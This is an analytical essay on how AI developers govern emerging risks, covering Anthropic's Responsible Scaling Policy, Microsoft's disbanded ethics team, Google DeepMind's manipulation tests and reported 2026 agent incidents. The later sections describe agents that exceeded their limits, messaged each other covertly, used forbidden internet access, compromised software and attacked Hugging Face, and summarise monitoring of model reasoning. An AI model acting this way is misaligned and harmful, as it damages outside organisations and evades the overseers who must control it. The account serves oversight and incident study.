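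Combining the three teams could help with risks that span their subjects, because each team working separately might regard its own finding as minor. For example, the Frontier Red Team might find that a model can do most of an accountant's work, the Societal Impacts team might see firms starting to use it that way, and the economists could look for an effect on hiring.

Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's agenda on 7 May. The agenda covers four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and AI that speeds up AI research. Some of the questions differ greatly from those that release tests address. For example, the researchers want to know what happens to people's beliefs when a large part of the population consults the same few models, and how professions will train experts if AI takes over the work of junior staff.

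The agenda also includes a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly. The drill would test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions. The researchers also want to find measurements of AI research that could give early warning of such a period. So far these are questions to study, with no dates set. Anthropic describes the agenda as a living document and expects new questions to emerge.

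The teams have published a good deal since March. In June the Frontier Red Team reported on how much models speed up attacks that exploit publicly known vulnerabilities, which remain dangerous on unpatched devices. It later offered open-source projects an opt-in vulnerability scanner. Anthropic has also surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. The surveys could reveal worries that users never mention in a conversation, but people can report only the problems they have noticed.

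Much of this work is for the public. Anthropic defined the Institute's goal as telling the world what it learns and working with outsiders on the risks. Publishing a finding lets academics challenge it, helps governments prepare, and prevents managers from quietly forgetting it. But the company still controls the data. It has also filed to sell shares on the stock market, which gives it more reason to care about the impression that bad news about its models makes.

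Anthropic writes that the Institute will shape its decisions too. Its best example is Project Glasswing, but that depends on the Frontier Red Team, which was closely tied to release tests before the Institute existed. Zoë Hitzig, one of the Institute's first employees, is responsible for connecting the economic research to the training and development of models. This might give the economists influence they would otherwise lack, but Anthropic has not described changing any model as a result.

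The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Institute no role. Subject experts, who may include members of the Frontier Red Team, assess the risks the policy covers, and other concerns are left to societal impacts research. If the Societal Impacts team found that heavy users were losing the ability to think critically, it could publish the result and tell product managers, but it could not use the policy to require a response before the next launch.

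### Who decides about a release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy, proposes changes to it, checks that the work has enough resources, and approves decisions to train or release models. Staff can report possible violations to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees how well Anthropic serves humanity's long-term interests. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

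| Question | Frontier Red Team | Societal Impacts team | Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Find out what models can do and anticipate what comes next | Study how people use AI and how it affects them | Carry out the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Protected time | Exploratory projects beside required tests, but no reserved hours described | Research is the main task, but no reserved hours described | None described |
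| Models and data | Advanced models and practice networks | Usage data through Clio, and surveys | Risk assessments and reports of violations |
| Decision rights | None described | None described | Approves training and release decisions |
| Reporting | The Institute, under Clark | The Institute, under Clark | Shares decisions with the board and the Trust |

The agenda describes one possible connection between these columns. Anthropic expects the Institute's work to become an important source for the Trust, which can request an outside review of a Risk Report. A researcher could therefore get an unwelcome finding to the Trust even if the officer had not acted on it. But this would take time, and the Trust's request would not by itself stop a release.

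### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals for improving safety. Anthropic does not treat the goals as firm commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them. It hopes that publishing the dates will secure effort for work that conflicts with commercial priorities, which is also the aim of protected time.

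The first few months gave mixed results. By April the company had completed a report on data retention and started two "moonshot" projects, which explore unusual ways to protect its models from very well-funded attackers. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the moonshot work from 15 May to 30 September and moved the resources to a broad upgrade of its existing security. It argued that the upgrade would do more for safety, and it may well be right. But the delay is also what March's theory predicts, since Anthropic postponed the work with the more distant and uncertain returns. Because the dates were public, outsiders could at least see the change and read the reasons for it.

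None of the goals in the May roadmap is to search for risks that Anthropic has not listed. The company wants its own red team to become better than hundreds of outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards, but those safeguards guard against dangers it already knows about. The goal it calls "eyes on everything" comes closest. By January 2027, Anthropic wants central records of all critical model development work, with AI searching them for worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. Staff would then at least have records to examine if something strange happened.

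Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes the risks of its models, the evidence, the safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, which helps readers question what it left out. But the policy does not require Anthropic to search for new risks or to list the signals that staff considered and dismissed. SaferAI's assessors found no commitment to such a search in an earlier version either.

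The procedure does give people some chances to notice a gap. Anthropic asks colleagues to criticise each draft and point out missing analysis, and it shares the full report with at least 200 employees. The fixed schedule also gives staff a chance to raise a concern when no launch is near, as OpenAI's monthly Preparedness reports did before the company dropped them.

Outside reviewers could find gaps too, but Anthropic has to use them only in certain cases, such as when the Trust requests it, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Even then, reviewers mainly judge the reasoning about risks already identified. Anthropic could also ask them which danger they would have added, which would make the review more useful for emerging risks.

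### The commitment to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, in criticism to which Amodei replied, also objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

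Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Amodei also defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

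The argument has some force, since a pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals caught up within months. But each rival could give the same reason for continuing. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and a company that may drop its promise whenever competition becomes serious gives the others little reason to make one.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it meets their standard. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.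 Version 3.1 made explicit that it also remains free to pause for other reasons.

The change may matter less than it seems for risks that nobody has listed, because the old commitment depended on defined capability levels and could also have missed an unfamiliar danger. The Mythos delay did not seem to depend on a threshold either. The loss is greater for known risks, because outsiders could once point to a level and ask whether Anthropic had the required safeguards.

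A model now counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to become twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This does not establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy uses a different baseline and the cause of the acceleration also matters. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands under its policy.

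## Anticipation groups beside company-wide review at Microsoft and Google DeepMind

At Microsoft and Google DeepMind, small groups tried to anticipate harm while larger bodies set rules and reviewed projects across the company. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team warned in 2022 that an image generator could copy living artists, and the company closed the team in March 2023. Google DeepMind's researchers published a study of manipulation by AI in April 2024, and 17 months later the company added manipulation to the capabilities it tests for.

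### Three bodies at Microsoft

Three of Microsoft's AI ethics groups had clearly different tasks. Aether, short for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research", was a committee of specialists from across the company that advised senior leaders on difficult questions. The Office of Responsible AI created rules and principles for the whole company. The Ethics and Society team worked with the people who designed particular products. In the three-lines model, all three look like advisers, since the managers of each product still owned its risks.

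The most detailed account of the team is Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. One former employee recalled that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where there were none. The second task matters most for emerging risks, because an office that applies rules needs someone to notice risks that its rules don't cover.

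The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which players write imaginary reviews of a product. Each player gets a role as someone the product affects, a star rating, and an ethical principle to write about, such as fairness. A designer of an image generator might have to write a one-star review as an illustrator who has lost customers. The players then discuss what would have to go wrong for that review to be true.

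The game resembles what Boyarskaya and colleagues suggested, since it makes designers think about people who never use the product. A bad rating also makes a player imagine a failure, which an optimistic product team might not otherwise do. But the players are still designers guessing at other people's lives, and a real illustrator might have different complaints. The team published the game as part of a larger toolkit, so other companies could try it.

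### The warning about artists

In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL·E. Testers typed in an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, and found the results almost impossible to tell apart from the artist's own work. The team warned in a memo that artists could lose income and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand.

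In the memo, the team also questioned OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. The team doubted that someone who had typed a short request should own what was nearly a copy of an artist's work. It thought few artists had agreed to have their work used in training, and that many did not know it was happening.

The team proposed that Microsoft either block requests that named living artists or create a marketplace that offered an artist's work to people who searched for that artist's name. Employees told Platformer that the company did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true if Microsoft made some other change, but it is unclear what that change was.

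Part of the warning soon came true. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, accusing it of training on more than 12 million Getty images without permission. The lawsuit fits the team's point about consent better than its point about style, and it involved a different company. Still, the team had identified a serious dispute several months early, using a test that anyone could repeat in an afternoon.

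The team clearly completed the first two of the four steps from a weak signal to a changed rule, noticing something odd and working out what it meant. It also described the harm as a threat to Microsoft's brand, perhaps because a product manager is more likely to act on that than on harm to strangers' incomes. Whether anyone then took responsibility for the risk is disputed.

Platformer also mentions that written warnings from a group like this one can become evidence against the company in a lawsuit. The company therefore has some reason to prefer that nobody writes them down, even though dated records of early warnings would help its board judge whether anyone heeds them.

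### Why Microsoft closed the team

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told staff that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company could do to society. Montgomery declined, saying the pressures had not changed, but promised the team would not disappear.

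Those who stayed found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, quotes Microsoft's public statement but credits Platformer with the news, so the details of events inside the company depend on one outlet's sources.

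Microsoft said it closed the team because responsibility now lay elsewhere. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and it praised the team's "trailblazing work". Montgomery had made a similar argument in October, when he described a central hub passing its abilities and responsibilities to the teams that build the software.

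A specialist inside a product team hears about a feature while it is still easy to change, and colleagues may listen more readily to someone they work with every day. However, the specialist also works to the team's launch date. If routine work drives out planning, as March and Simon argued, the specialist will spend most of the time on whatever the next release requires. A warning about artists in general also belongs to no single product, so the people responsible for Bing and for Microsoft's design software could each reasonably leave it to the other.

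Bing's chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, and *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) cites its release as an example of an AI company being surprised by its own system. The team, cut from 30 people to seven, did not foresee the problem, and nobody knows whether it would have done so without the cuts. Its best-documented success concerned pictures, which are easier to test than a chatbot's behaviour over a long conversation.

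Microsoft's written safety framework is the best clue to how it handles emerging risks now. Judging by SaferAI's scores for the 2025 version, Microsoft is better on paper at checking whether staff follow its process than at looking for harms the process leaves out. These scores are only a rough guide to its practice in 2026. If the company has kept the arrangement Montgomery described, the people building a product are the first in a position to notice a harm the process leaves out.

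### Two councils at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has described two internal councils on its website. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams on their most consequential work. Google DeepMind listed its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads the company's work on responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works with the first council on extreme risks from much more powerful future systems.

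The second council's mandate is unusual for a standing committee because it mostly concerns the future. The council could still overlook unknown risks. Because it focuses on extreme risks, it could spend all its time on dangers that researchers have discussed for decades and never consider a slow harm such as dependence on a chatbot.

It is hard to tell what either council can stop. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind named both among the bodies that could approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) instead gives this kind of decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) adds a one-paragraph section on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and ways to escalate problems, but doesn't name either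 council. The councils' role may still be the same as before.

### The assistants report as a foresight exercise

In April 2024 Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which set out to anticipate the consequences of a technology that barely existed. It defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions for them. For example, if a user asked it to book a restaurant, it would check their calendar, search for a table and fill in the form.

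The report has 57 authors, mostly from Google DeepMind and Google Research, with others from several universities. One of them, Helen King, is a leader of the company's review process. Groups of ethicists, scientists, engineers and designers each investigated a subject, and outside experts commented on the drafts.

The authors call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but they wanted to base it on evidence from fields such as psychology, economics and computer science. They considered each problem at three levels: the technology, the way a person interacts with it, and the society around them. A model that gives good answers in a test can still do harm at the second or third level, for instance when millions of people rely on it for political news. The authors also argued, as Collingridge had, that anyone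 who waits to be sure about a technology will probably be too late to change it.

The risks they named include the following:

- assistants that manipulate their users or exploit their emotional dependence;
- accidents when an assistant misunderstands an instruction or pursues the wrong goal;
- help for cyberattacks and for propaganda aimed at individuals;
- assistants that share private information with one another;
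- biased information, when an assistant tries to fit what its user expects to hear;
- many assistants, each loyal to its own user, that together produce a bad result for everyone;
- a widening gap between people who have an assistant and people who don't.

Gabriel and colleagues expected their method to miss some risks that would become evident only in use, so they recommended continued monitoring. Because most of them were subject experts, they also expected blind spots, and suggested that experiments and the participation of affected people would help to correct them. The Ethics and Society team's game had a similar weakness, because designers stood in for the people they were worried about.

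### Three warnings and later events

The warning about emotional reliance was correct, at least in outline. OpenAI later found possible signs of it among ChatGPT's users. But the warning was hardly a prediction, because Replika's users had become attached to that app by 2020. A related paper from April 2024, by some of the same researchers, mentions a Belgian man who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. The report also described assistants' humanlike features as a concern, although a humanlike voice made no difference in OpenAI's study with MIT.

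The item about biased information looks more impressive in hindsight. An assistant that tells users what they expect to hear is close to a sycophantic one, and the report came out a year before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. But the chapter was mainly about politics and public debate, and a political scientist could have read it without thinking of a chatbot that praises a user's plan to stop taking medicine.

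The later evidence on manipulation comes mostly from experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. The paper's own research found that a Google model could change what people believed and did in an experiment. These results show that the ability exists, but they do not show widespread harm.

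*Trouble among agents.* The report's chapter on cooperation describes a collective action problem. If every assistant reserves tables at three restaurants so that its user can choose later, each user is better off, but the restaurants soon fill with bookings that nobody will use. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents caused a different kind of collective harm when they joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. These agents belonged to one developer and did harm by cooperating, whereas the chapter's concern was that assistants with different users would fail to cooperate.

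The report's definition of an assistant includes a user, and most of its chapters are about what could happen to that user or to society once the product is in use. None of the chapter summaries covers agents that attack an outside company during their developer's own tests, before there is any user. The summaries also omit AI that speeds up AI research, though Google DeepMind was evidently aware of the subject, since it appeared in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework a month after the report.

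The report deserves less credit than three partial successes might suggest. These three risks are easy to check because they later became news, but a fair test would start from everything in the report. The summaries also give no dates or probabilities, so a risk that hasn't appeared yet cannot count as a mistake. If a report names 30 plausible risks and each has a 40% chance of making the news within two years, about 12 will do so even if the report contains no special insight.

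Dardaman and Gupta describe an internal prediction market at Google in which more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. Some of the warnings in the assistants report could have become questions for such a market, each with a date and a clear test. This would work for "Will a developer report that more than 1 in 1,000 users show signs of emotional reliance by the end of 2025?", but not for deeper questions such as what a good relationship with an assistant would be.

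### How manipulation became a tested capability

Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company later added manipulation to the framework.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind's researchers publish the assistants report and a separate paper on manipulation |
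| May 2024 | Version 1.0 covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| February 2025 | Version 2.0 covers misuse and AI that deceives its developers |
| September 2025 | Version 3.0 adds a level for harmful manipulation |
| March 2026 | Researchers publish the methods and detailed results of the manipulation tests |
| April 2026 | Version 3.1 keeps the level and raises the recommended security |

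The separate paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes two kinds of persuasion, rational and manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases in their thinking or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken their ability to decide for themselves. Real conversations often mix the two, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also makes a client feel ashamed.

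The paper treats chatbots as a new kind of danger because they can adjust their approach to each reply, influence someone in small steps over a long period, and hold far more conversations than people can review. El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. An attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, so a company can look for such attempts before release.

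Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement of version 3.0, that the new level "builds on and operationalizes" earlier work on the mechanisms of manipulation. In the copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki's *Google DeepMind* page, those words link to the paper by El-Sayed and colleagues.

The assistants report is less clearly linked to the new rule. The announcement does not mention it, and El-Sayed and colleagues cite it only as an example of work on assistants. However, 12 of their 20 authors also worked on the report, which has its own chapter on manipulation, and Helen King is an author of both the report and the announcement. The two projects seem likely to have influenced each other, but that is an inference from names and dates. The announcement does establish that research by some of the same people led to the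 rule.

Regulation may also have mattered. Harmful manipulation is one of the four default risks in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which appeared in July 2025, two months before version 3.0. Google had said it would sign the Code, and Google DeepMind used the EU's term "systemic risk" in the part of version 3.0 about updates. Google DeepMind could have taken its definitions and tests from the research and its deadline from the Code. OpenAI's framework for regulators also covers manipulation, so the Code seems to have influenced more than one developer.

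### What the new level requires

A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, so that severe additional harm could reasonably be expected. The company marks the level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. This label is useful because it let the company start testing before the science was settled, whereas OpenAI's 2025 criteria require a reliable measure before a risk can join the tracked list.

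A model should cross an "alert threshold" before it reaches a critical level. The company then studies the risk and plans a response. If the model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, and someone with the right authority must accept it before public release.

The company already had tests when it announced the level. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that these evaluations became the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

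Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of these studies on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The subjects were public policy, investment and health. A participant in the investment study, for example, would go through these steps:

1. She divides an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one.
2. She exchanges at least five messages with the model, which is secretly trying to steer her towards one of the funds.
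3. She divides the money again.
4. She decides whether to stake a bonus of $1 on her choice, and whether she would like to discuss it with a financial adviser.

The researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations. In others, they gave it the same hidden goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive. A third group of participants read cards that also favoured one side instead of talking to the model. The participants all learned afterwards that the funds were fictitious.

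The researchers also used another AI model to count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the conversations about public policy. They had first checked this model against human judgements. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. At the lower rate, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic if each reply were independent. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share may be smaller.

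Using more tactics did not reliably increase the model's influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's views more than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. On investment, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening a view people already held, but not at reversing one. On health, it was the best at reversing a view, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening one. A company that counted only manipulative phrases could therefore misjudge how far a model can influence people.

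Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer that tests only British and American volunteers, as much earlier research did, could miss how its model affects people elsewhere.

The experiments compared a chatbot with static cards on a screen, so part of the effect may come from having a conversation, and an honest chatbot might have persuaded people too. Akbulut and colleagues accept this and call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. The researchers also could not ethically cause real harm. Losing a dollar on an imaginary fund is far from severe harm, so somebody still has to judge what result would mean that a model had reached the critical level. King adds that behaviour in these studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

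### Version 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, it was the first version without a press release, although the company added a note to its September announcement.

The main innovation is a lower threshold, the "tracked capability level", for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models that understand their situation well and can get around basic supervision, so that the company cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. Tracked levels could help with emerging risks because they require staff to respond before a danger becomes severe.

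Google DeepMind has no tracked level for manipulation, though it could add one. For now, a model that does moderate harm to many people's judgement would fall below the only threshold. The company also treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to cause harm, but a lonely person can come to depend on a friendly chatbot without anyone misusing it. So although the assistants report covered both emotional dependence and manipulation, only manipulation has a level in the framework for severe risks. Google's other safety practices may cover emotional dependence.

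Version 3.1 also gives more detail on finding new risks. The company says that its continuing research considers a wide range of risks and draws on its own lists, its experts and outside studies. It also promises to learn from incidents after release, but only those related to risks already in the framework. This partly answers the complaint that version 3.0 had become vague about monitoring. The framework does not require any team to look for other risks by a particular date, or the company to record which candidate risks it considered and rejected.

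### Why the two warnings fared differently

The groups whose work is best documented had similar weaknesses on paper.

| Question | Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Authors of the assistants report | Google DeepMind's manipulation researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Help designers foresee harm and apply principles | Anticipate the effects of AI assistants | Define manipulation and measure it |
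| Protected time | None described; most staff moved in 2022 | None described beyond the report | None described, but the work continued for about two years |
| Models and data | Bing Image Creator before its launch | Research literature and experts | Gemini 3 Pro and thousands of participants |
| Decision rights | None described | None described | None described |
| Reporting | The AI organisation, under Montgomery | Published report | Published papers; tests used under the framework |

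None of these groups appears to have had the power to stop anything, so differences in authority do not explain why one warning became a rule and the other became a disputed memo. Difficulty of measurement does not explain it either, because Microsoft's team could have shown people pairs of pictures and counted how often they mistook the copy for the original, which is much simpler than measuring manipulation.

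Continuity of staff is a better explanation. Most of the people who wrote the 2024 paper on manipulation did not work on the 2026 study, but El-Sayed and Akbulut, its first two named authors, worked on both. With new colleagues, they turned a definition into an experiment that others could repeat. By contrast, Microsoft's researchers had moved to other roles or lost their jobs within months of writing their memo.

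The immediate consequences of acting probably mattered too. At Microsoft, blocking the names of living artists would have removed something users wanted just before a launch that senior executives were eager to see. Adding an exploratory level to Google DeepMind's framework delays nothing until a model reaches that level. If that happens shortly before an important Gemini release, Google DeepMind will face a choice much more like Microsoft's.

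## How developers learned of their agents' unauthorised actions in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks by themselves, repeatedly exceeded the limits their developers had set. Some of the worst surprises came from models that developers were still testing, whereas Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and Google DeepMind's researchers had warned about harm from products that the public would use. Developers often learned of the agents' actions late, and Anthropic did so only after a competitor had announced an incident of its own.

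An empty cell in the table means that the detail is unknown.

| Incident | Date of the event | Developer knew | Disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, though OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the Australian government | |
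| Anthropic, three breaches | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth breach | January | August | September | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a British government test | | | 4 August, by the UK AI Security Institute | Apparently the institute |
| Google's test | May | | September, when Google confirmed it | |

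OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of three breaches and about seven months to discover a fourth. The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident after twelve weeks, although OpenAI had known since August.

Victims did not always notice the unauthorised actions either. When Anthropic disclosed incidents affecting three organisations in July, it had reached two of them, and neither had detected anything. A developer therefore cannot take the absence of complaints as evidence that its agents have stayed within their limits.

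### Earlier signs at OpenAI

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after finding stolen login details in its own investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that the company had already replaced two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the episode.

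By then, people at OpenAI had seen related signs at least three times. The company described them on 26 August in a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents using internet access they should not have had | Unknown; the leaders of the July response did not know about the messages |
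| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced odd activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised a piece of shared software | They took it offline, repaired it and told the supplier; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity | They began stopping the tests and made the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

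In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed messages of the kind the agents later used to coordinate it. OpenAI did not name the team in either account or explain whom it told. The responders of 27 June found the messages too, about a month after the team did, yet OpenAI writes that their existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Those leaders had apparently not heard about the messages from either group of employees.

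Staff responded competently in early July. They closed the flaw they knew about, withdrew the agents' login details and warned the supplier within a day. But they treated the problem as a software fault, as the engineers did in the hypothetical case of the bank and the booking service. On 8 July, agents found another way to exchange messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI failed both to notice warning signs and to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts the criticism. In its shorter account, it says that weaknesses in its response to early signs contributed to the incident, and that it should have acted on some of those signs sooner.

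OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring software, which checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The software existed in July but did not run on these tests. The estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the software with hindsight. An alert a day ahead would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and nobody stopped it on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

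### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic started searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three breaches by 24 July. The evidence had been in the company's records since April. Until the search, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

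The first search missed a set of records that contained the fourth breach, from January. Employees found the set in August while gathering records for METR, which had not yet started its investigation of the breaches.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those incidents consisted of seven test runs, so the filter had passed on about 1.3 million records for each of those runs. No team of people could read 9.2 million records, so the company depends on one AI model to judge the behaviour of another.

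Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Amodei on 2 September that nothing in Anthropic's answers to his questions suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the breaches (Casar, 2026). He asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic beforehand, and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network records of the tests. Anthropic had said in July that neither it nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, knew about the mistake in the set-up. Casar's questions were still reasonable, because someone could have seen strange traffic without knowing its cause.

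Anthropic took longer to understand the breaches than to find them. In July it thought the breaches were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In its later assessment, the company admitted it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

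### Whether anyone had foreseen the coordination

OpenAI let two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spend six days on its premises examining the Hugging Face attack. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. OpenAI says the coordination was unexpected and describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

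Others had expected such behaviour in general terms, but not in detail. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wrote that it "was already predicted long ago", but added that they had made no accurate predictions of the details. Google DeepMind's 2024 report on AI assistants covered problems among agents, though mainly of a different kind. OpenAI's 2025 framework had research categories for long-range autonomy and for undermining safeguards. Either could have covered agents teaming up during a test, but neither mentioned that behaviour.

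OpenAI had more reason than most developers to consider that agents might communicate without authorisation, because it was training models to share work with other agents through an official tool. The company now believes this training also taught the models to communicate where it had not provided the tool. When staff reviewed the records of one training run, they found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run. OpenAI could have learned this earlier, but no one seems to have looked for it.

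No team at OpenAI appears to have been responsible for the risk. The company has not named one, and it has promised to specify which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a test, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear. OpenAI also acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Information that fits no existing category is the last of the reasons Hopkins lists for organisations missing warnings.

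The outside investigation could not establish who knew what. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives 26 June as the start of the period it covered. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI missed its most important warning. OpenAI is therefore the only source on that warning, and it has told the public very little about it.

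### Failing to imagine and failing to act

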